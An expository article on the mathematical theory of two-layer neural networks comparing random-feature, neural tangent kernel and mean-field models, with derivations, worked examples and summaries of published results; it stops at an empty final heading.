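# Random-feature, neural tangent kernel and mean-field models of neural networks: what each can and cannot prove about deep learning

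## Two-layer networks and three ways to simplify them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives roughly the right answers. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, is now used for image recognition, translation and chatbots. Its mathematics is hard, and much of what theorists have proved concerns simplified models, of which the best known are the random-feature model, the neural tangent kernel and the mean-field model. In its simplest form, each starts from a network with only two layers of weights and changes one thing to make the mathematics manageable. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still divide the theory of infinitely wide networks into a kernel regime, where the network's internal features barely change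 during training, and a mean-field regime, where they do change.

### The network and its training

A two-layer network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (the pixel brightnesses of a photograph, say), and computes

f(x) = (α/m) Σ u_j σ(θ_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Neuron j has its own list of d first-layer weights, θ_j. It multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds the products to get θ_j·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation. A standard choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output weights u_j combine the neurons into a single prediction. The number of neurons, m, is the width. The output scale α is an untrained constant, and its value largely determines which of the simplified models describes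 the network.

Training uses n examples, each an input x_i with a known answer y_i. The training loss is the average squared error, (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))². The test error, which is what users of the network care about, is the same average over fresh examples from the same source. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how steeply the loss changes with each weight, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent uses only one or a few examples at each step. Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Weight decay is the most common form of regularisation, which means adding a penalty to keep the fitted function simple.

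### Why successful training was a puzzle

A function is convex, like a bowl, when the straight line joining any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. On a convex loss, gradient descent with small enough steps cannot get trapped, because any point where the slope is zero is a lowest point.

When the first layer is fixed, the squared loss of a two-layer network is convex in the output weights u. Each prediction f(x_i) is then linear in u, so each squared error is convex in u, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

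The loss is not convex in the first-layer weights, as an example with two neurons shows. Let the input be a single number, take α = 1 and u₁ = u₂ = 2, and use ReLU, so that f(x) = max(0, θ₁x) + max(0, θ₂x). The two training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1. The weights (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, −1) fit them perfectly, and so do (−1, 1), since swapping the two neurons doesn't change the function. Halfway between these solutions, at (0, 0), f is zero everywhere and the loss is 1. If the loss were convex, it could not be higher there than at the two solutions.

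A bigger problem than the hump arises when both first-layer weights start out positive. Both neurons then output zero at x = −1, and small changes to their weights leave that output at zero, so the second example contributes nothing to the gradient. Gradient descent brings θ₁ + θ₂ to 1 and stops there with a loss of ½. Retraining the output weights would not help.

Real networks have far more weights, so one would expect far more such traps. Yet gradient descent usually gets them close to the lowest possible training loss. Explaining how it does so is the optimization question in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023). In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) distinguish two possibilities, that bad local minima are absent or that training somehow avoids them. In their review *Mathematical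 Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) also note the odd fact that two training runs from different random starts generally end with similar predictions, as they would in a convex problem.

Width seems to be part of the answer. In the toy example, gradient descent fails only if every neuron starts with the same sign. With random signs, this happens half the time for two neurons and once in 512 times for ten. Fang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a less contrived setting, training networks of several widths to imitate a fixed network of four neurons. A network with m = 4 can represent the target exactly, but theirs got stuck at a local minimum, while wider networks came progressively closer to the target.

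The usual hypothesis is that when a network has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and one of them lies close to almost any random starting point. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this "essentially conjectural" in general. They point out that having more weights than examples is not enough, because a model might have millions of weights of which only a few affect its output. The simplified models came partly from attempts to prove the hypothesis, or something like it, under specific conditions.

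### Features, kernels and a fit by hand

A feature is any function of the input that the last layer combines linearly. If the first layer is frozen, the outputs σ(θ_j·x) are features, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Write φ(x) for the list of all m of them, each divided by √m. The kernel that belongs to these features is

k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) = (1/m) Σ σ(θ_j·x) σ(θ_j·x′),

a measure of similarity that is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both inputs.

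Now fit a function f(x) = w·φ(x) by minimising the training loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights in w. Any part of w at right angles to every φ(x_i) leaves all the training predictions unchanged and only adds to the penalty, so the best w contains no such part. It must be a combination of the training points' own features, w = Σ c_i φ(x_i), and therefore

f(x) = Σ c_i k(x_i, x), with i running from 1 to n.

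The prediction is now a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, and the features no longer appear explicitly. There are n unknown coefficients however many features there are, so it makes sense to let m go to infinity. This method is kernel ridge regression. The coefficients solve the linear equations (K + nλI)c = y, where K is the n-by-n table of similarities among the training points and I is the identity matrix.

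Two training points are enough to do it by hand. Take the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which equals 1 for identical inputs and fades to 0 for distant ones. Let the answer be 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. The similarity between the two points is exp(−½) ≈ 0.607. With no penalty the equations are

c₁ + 0.607 c₂ = 1
0.607 c₁ + c₂ = 0

The second equation gives c₂ = −0.607 c₁. Putting that into the first gives 0.632 c₁ = 1, so c₁ ≈ 1.582 and c₂ ≈ −0.960. The resulting curve passes through both training points and predicts about 0.549 at x = 0.5, where there was no example.

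With a penalty of λ = 0.1, nλ is 0.2, so the diagonal coefficients rise from 1 to 1.2. The solution is now c₁ ≈ 1.119 and c₂ ≈ −0.566. The curve no longer hits its targets. It gives 0.776 at x = 0 and 0.113 at x = 1, for a training loss of about 0.031. In return, the function's squared RKHS norm (the kernel's measure of its size, here w·w = Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j)) falls from 1.58 to 0.80. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how noisy the targets were.

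The answers y enter this calculation only through c. They do not affect k, which is fixed in advance and determines which inputs count as similar. This is the main limitation of every method with fixed features, and it explains most of the differences between the three models.

### Random features

The random-feature model freezes the first layer at its random starting values and trains only the output weights. It builds on earlier work on untrained networks. Neal (1994) showed that if the output weights follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, a network with random weights converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden neurons grows without limit. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and its kernel describes how those values vary together. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, worked out the kernel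 for particular activations. Neal wanted a sensible prior over functions for Bayesian statistics, and his analysis did not involve gradient descent.

In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht worked in the opposite direction, starting with a kernel and drawing random features whose products average to it. Their aim was to reduce computation. Kernel ridge regression takes time that grows as n³ and memory that grows as n², as Liu, Huang and colleagues recount in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), whereas a linear fit on m features takes time proportional to nm². For the Gaussian kernel above, their method draws ω from the standard normal distribution and uses the features cos(ωx) and sin(ωx). The products of these features for two inputs add up to cos(ω(x − x′)), whose average over all ω is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The probability that an average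 over D draws misses this value by ε or more is at most 2exp(−Dε²/2), so with 1,000 draws the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is below 1.4%.

The speed-up was large but depended on the features. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, an exact support vector machine (a kernel method for classification) took 44 hours to reach 2.2% error. Random features that record which cell of a random grid an input falls into reached the same error in 25 minutes. The random cosines and sines took 71 minutes and still had 11.6% error.

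Rahimi and Recht's *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008) then dropped the target kernel. Their method draws the first layer from any convenient distribution, freezes it, and fits the output weights by convex optimisation, so the model is the two-layer network above with θ fixed. This partly revived an older idea, since the earliest neural networks also had a randomly wired bottom layer. Rahimi and Recht proved that the test error exceeds the best achievable within a certain class of functions by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√m. The class contains only functions that put no more weight on a feature than a constant times the probability of drawing it. If the target puts a lot of weight on features that are rarely drawn, the constant becomes huge and the bound is too loose to be useful.

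### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, kept all the layers in training. What they simplified was the range over which the weights move. Near its random start, a network is almost a linear function of small changes in its weights, in the same way that a short stretch of a curve is almost a straight line. Writing Δu_j and Δθ_j for the changes, and σ′ for the slope of σ, the two-layer network becomes

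f(x) ≈ f_start(x) + (α/m) Σ [Δu_j σ(θ_j·x) + u_j σ′(θ_j·x) Δθ_j·x],

where the u_j and θ_j on the right are the starting values. This is a linear fit again, on a larger set of features. The m random features σ(θ_j·x) are still there, and the first layer adds m×d new ones of the form u_j σ′(θ_j·x) times an input coordinate. For a network of width 1,000 on images of 28 by 28 pixels, that makes 785,000 features where the random-feature model has 1,000. They remain random, however, because the starting weights determine all of them. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the kernel that belongs to this larger set.

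In a finite-width network, the tangent features change as the weights move, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, with the right scaling, the kernel of a network of any fixed depth becomes non-random, has an explicit formula, and stays constant throughout training. Training can then be analyzed in terms of the function f, in which the loss is convex, instead of the weights, in which it is not. Gradient descent on a very wide network amounts to fitting with a fixed kernel.

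For two layers, the right scaling is α = √m. Each neuron then contributes about 1/√m to the output, so if the weights of each of the m neurons shift by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by about 1. The function can therefore change as much as training requires while each weight barely moves, which is commonly called lazy training.

### Mean-field limits

With α = 1, by contrast, each neuron's share of the output is 1/m, so the output changes appreciably only if the neurons move appreciably. The linear approximation then fails, and another description is needed. Four groups independently developed one around 2018: Mei and colleagues; Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

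They all track the distribution of neurons instead of individual neurons. The order of the neurons doesn't affect f, so a network of width m is equivalent to a collection of m points (u_j, θ_j), each with 1/m of the total mass. As m goes to infinity, the collection becomes a probability distribution ρ, and f(x) is the average of uσ(θ·x) over ρ. This average is linear in ρ, so the loss is convex in ρ. In the toy example, the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give the same distribution, with half the mass at 1 and half at −1, so the hump between them disappears.

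Mei and colleagues credit the convexity to older work and warn that it does not settle the optimisation question. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously, so mass cannot jump from one region to another even where a jump would lower the loss. In the toy example, if ρ starts with all its mass on positive θ, none of it ever reaches the negative side, and the loss stays at ½ even with infinitely many neurons.

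Chizat and Bach therefore assume that the starting distribution is spread out enough, and that σ has a certain scaling property, as ReLU does. Under those conditions, if the training flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Mei and colleagues instead add random noise to gradient descent, which spreads the neurons around. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden treat the neurons as interacting particles and estimate the error from finite width, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m. They use formal asymptotic arguments, not complete proofs.

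### The comparison as it stood in 2021

Fang and colleagues compare the three models in their review, which gives a fair picture of what theorists believed at the start of 2021. Later results are relevant to all five rows of their table.

| Property | Random features | Neural tangent kernel | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a special initialisation | yes | yes | no |
| Can include regularisation | yes | no | yes |
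| Type of features | random | random | discriminative |
| Quantitative bounds on computation | yes | yes | open |
| Applies to deep networks | yes | yes | open |

The "no" entry for mean-field initialisation means that the model does not depend on keeping the weights near starting values of a particular scale. This entry is a little generous, because Chizat and Bach's theorem fails without a suitably spread starting distribution. The NTK has a "no" for regularisation because ordinary weight decay pulls the weights away from their starting values, out of the small neighbourhood where the linear approximation holds. In a footnote, Fang and colleagues make exceptions for a very small penalty and for a penalty on the distance from the starting values, but remark that practitioners do not use the second.

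"Discriminative" features are those that training has adapted to the task. The proofs for fixed features gave explicit counts of the neurons and steps needed, whereas the mean-field theorems mostly guaranteed only eventual convergence, with no rate under general conditions.

The last row overstates the kernel models' abilities more than any other row. Fang and colleagues caution in the table's caption that random features and the NTK remain linear models even on a deep network, so they make little use of its layers. A "yes" in that row means that the analysis extends to deep networks, but it doesn't explain why depth helps.

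## Limits of very wide networks under each scaling

Networks of finite width are awkward to analyse because each random initialization gives a different network. As the width grows, the randomness averages out and the network behaves increasingly like a simpler object that does not depend on the random draw, either a fixed kernel or a distribution of neurons that changes during training. Fairly elementary calculations give both limits and show why the output scale α determines which one applies.

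### Random features as an average over neurons

The random-feature kernel of a network of width m is an average of m terms σ(θ_j·x) σ(θ_j·x′), one per neuron. The weights θ_j are independent draws from one starting distribution, ρ₀. The terms are therefore independent random numbers with the same expectation, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches that expectation:

k(x, x′) = E[σ(θ·x) σ(θ·x′)], with θ drawn from ρ₀.

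The typical error is the standard deviation of one term divided by √m, so halving it takes four times as many neurons.

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form whenever ρ₀ favours no direction. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, take it from earlier work by Cho and Saul. If the entries of θ are independent standard Gaussians, it reads

k(x, x′) = |x| |x′| [(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / (2π),

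where φ is the angle between the two inputs. For inputs of length 1, the kernel is 0.5 when they coincide, 0.159 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions, because no neuron is then active on both. In the right-angle case a single neuron's term has mean 0.159 and standard deviation 0.474. With 100 neurons the typical error is about 0.047, or 30% of the true value. With 10,000 it is about 3%.

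The trained function converges along with the kernel. With a positive penalty, small errors in the kernel cause only small errors in the n coefficients c_i of the ridge fit. At the solution each output weight satisfies

αu_j = Σ c_i σ(θ_j·x_i), with i running from 1 to n.

The right-hand side depends on j only through θ_j, so, as Fang and colleagues show, one can treat the output weight as a function u(θ) in the limit. The network then becomes the integral of αu(θ)σ(θ·x) over ρ₀. Training fits u and leaves ρ₀ unchanged. The output scale doesn't matter here, because doubling α halves every fitted u_j.

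### The tangent kernel has one part per layer

When both layers train, it helps to ask how fast the network's output changes. Take gradient descent with very small steps, which theorists call gradient flow. Each weight w then moves at speed −∂L/∂w, where L is the training loss, and for the squared loss this speed is (2/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) ∂f(x_i)/∂w. The output at a point x changes by ∂f(x)/∂w times that speed. Adding up over all the weights gives

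df(x)/dt = (2/n) Σ K(x, x_i) (y_i − f(x_i)), with i running from 1 to n,

where K(x, x′) is the sum, over every weight in the network, of the slope of f at x times the slope of f at x′. Nothing in this equation is an approximation yet. It holds at any width, with K evaluated at the current weights.

The slopes of a two-layer network are easy to write down. With respect to u_j, the slope is (α/m) σ(θ_j·x). With respect to θ_j, it is (α/m) u_j σ′(θ_j·x) x, a list of d numbers. Multiplying and summing gives

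K(x, x′) = (α²/m) [k_u(x, x′) + k_θ(x, x′)],

k_u(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ σ(θ_j·x) σ(θ_j·x′),

k_θ(x, x′) = (x·x′) (1/m) Σ u_j² σ′(θ_j·x) σ′(θ_j·x′).

Training the output weights contributes k_u, the random-feature kernel, and training the first layer contributes k_θ. Both are averages over neurons, so at random initialization they differ from their expectations by order 1/√m. The factor in front is 1 when α = √m, so this scaling gives a finite, nonzero kernel at an ordinary learning rate.

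For ReLU, σ′ is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. The limit of k_θ is therefore the product of x·x′, the average of u², and the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs, which is (π − φ)/(2π). For inputs of length 1 and standard Gaussian weights in both layers, the two parts are as follows.

| Angle between inputs | Output-layer part k_u | First-layer part k_θ | Sum |
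|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.167 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 0.054 | −0.083 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two layers give different measures of similarity. Through the first layer, an example at right angles to x has no influence on f(x), and one at 120° pushes f(x) slightly the wrong way.

In the infinite-width limit, K stays constant as the weights change, so the equation for f becomes linear. The training errors split into independent components along the eigenvectors of the n-by-n table of kernel values, and each component shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Components with the largest eigenvalues therefore shrink fastest, which Jacot and colleagues offer as a reason to stop training early. If the table is invertible and the network outputs zero at the start, training ends at the kernel fit with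 no penalty. If the starting output f_start is not zero, the kernel instead fits the shifted targets y_i − f_start(x_i), and f_start remains in the final prediction as random noise.

A standard trick removes that noise by giving every neuron (u, θ) a twin (−u, θ), so that the starting outputs cancel exactly. This doubles the number of neurons but leaves the kernel unchanged, because k_u and k_θ depend on u only through its square.

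The width a network needs for its kernel to be close to the limit also depends on the number of examples, n. If n and the input dimension d grow with the width m, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix may not converge even when each entry does. For k_θ, Misiakiewicz and Montanari bound the relative error of the whole matrix by about √((n + d)/(md)), up to logarithmic factors. So n should be compared with md, the number of first-layer weights, rather than m. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, a network of 10,000 neurons has 7.8 million first-layer weights, and the bound is about 0.09 before logarithmic factors.

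### Neurons as a moving distribution

In the mean-field limit, with α = 1, the average over the distribution ρ of neurons is the integral

f(x) = ∫ u σ(θ·x) dρ(u, θ).

At width m, the slope of f with respect to any one neuron's weights contains a factor of 1/m, so ordinary gradient descent would slow to a halt as m grows. The remedy is to multiply the learning rate by m. Define

g(u, θ) = −(2/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) u σ(θ·x_i), with i running from 1 to n.

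This is the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a little mass at the point (u, θ). Under gradient flow with the faster learning rate, each neuron moves straight down the slope of g:

du/dt = (2/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) σ(θ·x_i),

dθ/dt = (2/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) u σ′(θ·x_i) x_i.

The other neurons enter these equations only through the errors y_i − f(x_i), so a neuron's velocity depends on its own position and on ρ as a whole, but not on any other neuron individually.

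An equation for ρ follows in a few lines, which Mei (2019), in *Mean Field Theory and Tangent Kernel Theory of Neural Networks*, sets out. Take any smooth function ψ(u, θ) and watch its average over the neurons. By the chain rule, the average changes at the rate −∫ ∇ψ·∇g dρ. Integration by parts turns this into the integral of ψ times ∇·(ρ∇g), where ∇· is the divergence, which measures net flow out of a point. Since this works for every ψ, the distribution itself must satisfy

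∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇g).

This partial differential equation expresses conservation of mass, so the density at a point rises when more neurons flow in than out. The equation is nonlinear because g depends on ρ through the errors.

The same equation holds exactly for a finite network if interpreted suitably for point masses. Width affects the solution only through the starting distribution, which is m random points instead of a smooth ρ₀. Over a fixed training time, the gap between the two solutions shrinks roughly like 1/√m, though the constant grows quickly with training time. An early version of this estimate needed m to be much larger than the dimension d. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) removed that requirement in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, so the number of neurons needed depends on how regular the data and the activation are, not on the dimension itself.

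The equation can be solved for the network that has to output 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. Every output weight is fixed at 2, and half the neurons start at θ = a and half at θ = −a, for some small positive a. Both outputs equal a, so both errors are 1 − a, and the formula for dθ/dt gives da/dt = 2(1 − a). The solution is a(t) = 1 − (1 − a(0)) exp(−2t). From a(0) = 0.2, the two groups of neurons reach ±0.89 at time 1 and then approach ±1, where the network fits both points exactly. The neurons move by an amount comparable to the size of the weights, so the features change substantially during training.

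Convexity in ρ is also quick to check. Take two distributions ρ and ρ̃ with outputs f and f̃, and mix them in proportions 1 − s and s. Because the output is linear in the distribution, the mixture computes (1 − s)f + s f̃. For the squared loss L, a line of algebra gives

(1 − s)L(ρ) + sL(ρ̃) − L(mixture) = s(1 − s) (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − f̃(x_i))².

The right-hand side is never negative, so the loss of a mixture never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the losses. The same inequality holds for any loss that is convex in the predictions. Mixing two networks half and half means putting all their neurons side by side in a network of width 2m, which averages their outputs. Averaging their weights neuron by neuron usually does not average their outputs.

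### Why the output scale decides the regime

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. The output is α times an average over neurons, so the average has to change by about 1/α. If all the neurons move in a useful direction, each must move by about 1/α.

For one neuron with small changes Δu and Δθ, the largest terms that the linear approximation ignores are Δu σ′(θ·x) Δθ·x and ½u σ″(θ·x)(Δθ·x)², both of order 1/α². Averaging over the neurons and multiplying by α leaves an error of order 1/α. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but its error is also of order 1/α, because a fraction of about 1/α of the neurons switch on or off and each of these causes an error of about 1/α before averaging and scaling. These are upper estimates, since the ignored terms can partly cancel between neurons with output weights of opposite sign.

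For example, a single active ReLU neuron with u = 1 and θ·x = 1 has output 1. If both numbers increase by 0.01, the output becomes 1.01² = 1.0201, while the linear approximation gives 1.02. Multiplying by α = 100 turns this error of 0.0001 into 0.01, compared with a total change of about 2. If α = 1 and both numbers increase by 1, the output becomes 4, while the linear approximation gives 3, so the approximation misses a third of the change.

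The table below gives orders of magnitude for a network of m = 10,000 neurons. Its last column is the typical output before training, α/√m, when the output weights have random signs.

| Output scale α | Move per neuron | Ignored nonlinear term | Random output at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 |

At α = √m = 100, the linearised network is accurate to about 1%. At α = 1, the part that linearisation neglects is as large as the change itself, so one needs the mean-field equation instead. Raising α above 100 makes the linear approximation more accurate, but the random starting output becomes a problem unless twin neurons cancel it.

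Fang and colleagues checked the trend on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 10,000 neurons, the average distance between the weights and their starting values shrank as α increased. It also shrank as the width increased with α = √m. The constants in "about 1/α" depend on the data, though. At a width of 1,000, the linearised model matched the real network almost perfectly throughout training on an artificial 100-dimensional task, but visibly diverged from it on MNIST.

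### Laziness comes from scale, not width

Nothing in the estimate of the ignored term requires m to be large. Chizat and colleagues turned this observation into a criterion for any smooth model h(w) trained by gradient descent. A gradient step changes the loss and also changes the slopes of the model, which they write Dh. Training is lazy when the loss falls by a large fraction while the slopes change by only a small one. For the squared loss with target y*, this happens when

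κ = |h(w₀) − y*| × |D²h(w₀)| / |Dh(w₀)|²

is much smaller than 1. In words, κ is the distance to the target times the curvature of the model, divided by its squared slope, all at the starting weights w₀. Multiplying the model by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α². If the starting output stays bounded, κ therefore falls like 1/α.

A model with a single weight can be as lazy as a very wide network. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), start at w = 1, where the output is zero, and let the target be 1. The criterion gives κ = 2α/(2α)² = 1/(2α). With α = 1, the exact solution is w = √2 ≈ 1.414, but the linearised model stops at w = 1.5, where the true output is 1.25. With α = 100, the exact solution is w ≈ 1.00499, and the linearised model stops at w = 1.005, where the true output is 1.0025.

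Chizat and colleagues also proved that a model with zero starting output follows its linearisation when α is large. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by O(1/α), and the outputs of the true and linearised models differ by the same order. The bound on the weights follows from how the loss is scaled. To keep the speed of learning comparable across scales, they divide the loss by α², so it starts at R₀/α² for some constant R₀. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, so the integral of the squared speed over the run is at most R₀/α². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights therefore move at most √(T R₀)/α in time T.

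For two-layer networks with random starting weights whose contributions average to zero, their bound on the expected κ is, in the notation used here, a constant times

1/√m + 1/α.

The first term comes from the random starting output and the second from the scale. At m = 10,000, the sum is 0.02 for α = 100 and 1.01 for α = 1. The sum goes to zero whenever α grows with m, however slowly. Wide networks become lazy only because the usual choice α = √m ties the scale to the width. With α = 1, the network does not become lazy as m goes to infinity, and it approaches the mean-field limit.

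The size of the starting weights has a similar effect. Multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network by τ multiplies its output by τ², because both layers are scaled. In the criterion, this is equivalent to multiplying α by τ². Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network of 20 neurons on 15 points in two dimensions, with targets generated by a fixed network of three neurons. When the starting weights were small, the neurons moved to align with the directions of those three. When the starting weights were large, the neurons hardly moved. The training loss went to nearly zero in both cases, so a low training loss doesn't show which regime a network is in.

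### From mean-field to kernel as α grows

The mean-field equation contains the kernel limit as a special case. Suppose we keep the distribution ρ but restore the scale, so that f is α times the average over neurons. The gradients of f, and hence the neurons' speeds, grow by a factor of α. The output changes α² times as fast, with one factor of α from the neurons' speeds and the other from the scale in front of the average. If we measure time in units of 1/α², the output changes at a speed of order 1 and the neurons move at a speed of order 1/α.

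In these units, the equation for df/dt from the tangent-kernel derivation still holds at infinite width, with K replaced by its average over the current ρ. In this sense, gradient flow on an infinitely wide network is always kernel fitting, with a kernel that changes as the neurons move. The scale α sets how fast the kernel changes, and in the limit α → ∞ the kernel stays fixed.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari bound the gap between the errors of the true network and those of the frozen-kernel model. After time t, it is at most a constant times d^(3/2) t²/α if the output weights stay fixed. Training those weights multiplies the bound by a factor that tends to 1 as α grows. The kernel description is therefore good early in training, for a time that grows like √α. After that, the neurons have moved too far and the mean-field description applies instead. Dou and Liang had traced the difference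 between kernel and mean-field behaviour to the initial output weights. In the analysis by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, a single training run can show both at different times.

The bound requires the starting error to stay bounded as α grows, which holds if the output weights are independent of the first layer and average no more than about 1/α. It also requires a smooth, bounded activation, which excludes ReLU. The bound is probably very pessimistic. With α = √m, d^(3/2)/α is below 1 only if m exceeds d³, which is about 480 million neurons for a 784-pixel image. For the 100-dimensional experiment of Fang and colleagues, the same calculation gives a million neurons, but a thousand were enough.

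Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied all the scalings in which each layer's multiplier, each layer's starting variance and the learning rate are powers of the width. They excluded scalings under which the network's values blow up or its function never changes. Under each remaining scaling, either the features move in the limit or training is gradient descent with a fixed kernel, never both. The proof covers tanh and a smoothed ReLU, and training for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. A choice such as α = m^(1/4) therefore leads to a kernel in the limit. At m = 10,000, however, it means α = 10 and an ignored term of about 10%, and the behavior of real networks of finite width can easily fall between the two limits.

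Yang and Hu also point out that with a fixed kernel, the current function and the next training example determine the next function, whatever the weights are, but that this fails when features change during training. Their example is a ReLU network that computes zero at initialization and computes zero again after overly large steps have left every neuron inactive. Training can change the network in the first case but not in the second, whereas a fixed kernel would give the same update in both.

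### What each limit demands of initialisation and learning rates

The formula for K implies that the output changes at a speed of about ηα²/m at learning rate η. A speed of order 1 therefore needs η to be about m/α², which is 1 for the NTK scaling and m for the mean-field scaling. The mean-field rate is large for wide networks, for example 10,000 when m = 10,000, because it compensates for the factor 1/m in each neuron's gradient.

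| Requirement | Random features | Neural tangent kernel | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scale α | any | √m | 1 |
| Output weights at the start | any | mean zero, not all zero | draws from ρ₀ |
| Output at the start | no effect on the ridge fit | random, of order 1, unless twins cancel it | near 0 if the output weights average zero |
| Learning rate, output layer | small enough for a convex fit | order 1 | order m |
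| Learning rate, first layer | 0 | order 1 | order m |
| Movement of first-layer weights | none | order 1/√m | order 1 |

Under the NTK scaling, the output weights must not all start at zero, because k_θ would then vanish and the first layer's gradient would be zero at the start. The first-layer weights should not be too small either. Fang and colleagues found that the linear approximation broke down more easily when they drew the entries of θ with variance 1/d, as is common in practice, than with variance 1. This agrees with the effect of τ in the lazy-training criterion. In the mean-field limit, the output must start at zero if the weights are Gaussian with mean zero, and Yang and Hu proved the same for every limit in their family in which features move.

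The ratio of the two learning rates also matters because it sets the relative weight of the kernel's two parts. With rates η_u for the output layer and η_θ for the first layer, the effective kernel at α = √m is η_u k_u + η_θ k_θ. Equal rates weight both parts equally. Some proofs set η_u = η_θ/α, which makes the output-layer part negligible, so the kernel is approximately η_θ k_θ. Setting η_θ = 0 gives the random-feature model.

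In practice, the opposite is often true. To imitate this, Fang and colleagues gave the output weights a learning rate m/α times that of the first layer, or 100 times at m = 10,000 and α = 100. The output weights then move far from their starting values, which violates the usual assumptions of NTK theory. They argue that this does limited harm to the approximation, because the network is exactly linear in the output weights u and only movement in the first-layer weights θ causes error. Large initial learning rates and momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) are harder to justify, since both increased how far the weights moved in their experiments.

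With standard software settings, the network has no scaling factor in front, the output weights start with variance 1/m, and both layers share one learning rate. The output-layer part of the kernel is then about m times as large as the first-layer part. Yang and Hu showed that the learning rate must shrink like 1/m to keep the outputs from blowing up, and in their tests on small colour photographs the largest usable rate did shrink this way. At such a rate, the first layer of a two-layer network contributes only about 1/m of the change in the output. A very wide two-layer network with default settings therefore trains almost like a random-feature model, even though its first layer is not frozen.

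The mean-field limit restricts the step size in another way. The 2019 analysis by Mei and colleagues requires a step size well below 1/d, with the factor m already included, for stochastic gradient descent to follow the differential equation. One unit of training time then takes at least on the order of d steps, and at least as many examples if each step uses a fresh one.

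## Proofs that training reaches a low loss

The limit theorems describe how a very wide network trains, but they don't establish whether its loss becomes small, or how many neurons and steps that takes. For random features, training is a convex problem, and textbook arguments mostly answer these questions. The neural tangent kernel proofs handle a non-convex problem, but they assume widths far beyond those of any real network. For the mean-field model, the first proofs gave no bounds on width or training time, and later bounds hold only under demanding conditions.

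### Random features

With the first layer frozen, the network is f(x) = w·φ(x), and only the output weights w train. Let L(w) be the training loss and w* any fixed choice of weights to compare with. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, follow the quantity

J(t) = t (L(w_t) − L(w*)) + ½|w_t − w*|²

during gradient flow. It changes at the rate

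L(w_t) − L(w*) − ∇L·(w_t − w*) − t|∇L|².

Since L is convex, its graph never dips below its tangent plane at w_t, so the first three terms add up to at most zero. J therefore never rises, which gives

L(w_t) − L(w*) ≤ |w_0 − w*|²/(2t).

If training starts at w = 0 and w* has length 1, the loss at time 100 is at most 0.005 above L(w*). A ridge penalty of λ|w|² improves the rate because it gives the loss a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction, so the gap to the minimum shrinks at least as fast as exp(−4λt).

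The width affects both bounds only through how small L(w*) can be. With at least as many neurons as examples, the frozen features can usually fit any labels exactly, but the weights that do so may be large, and the time in the bound grows with the square of their size. E and colleagues prove a better result for targets that are averages of neurons over the starting distribution, with weights no larger than a constant A. For such a target, m random neurons can reach a mean squared error of (A²/m)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))², with probability 1 − δ, using a w* no longer than A. If A = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.001.

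### Why a wide network can fit any labels

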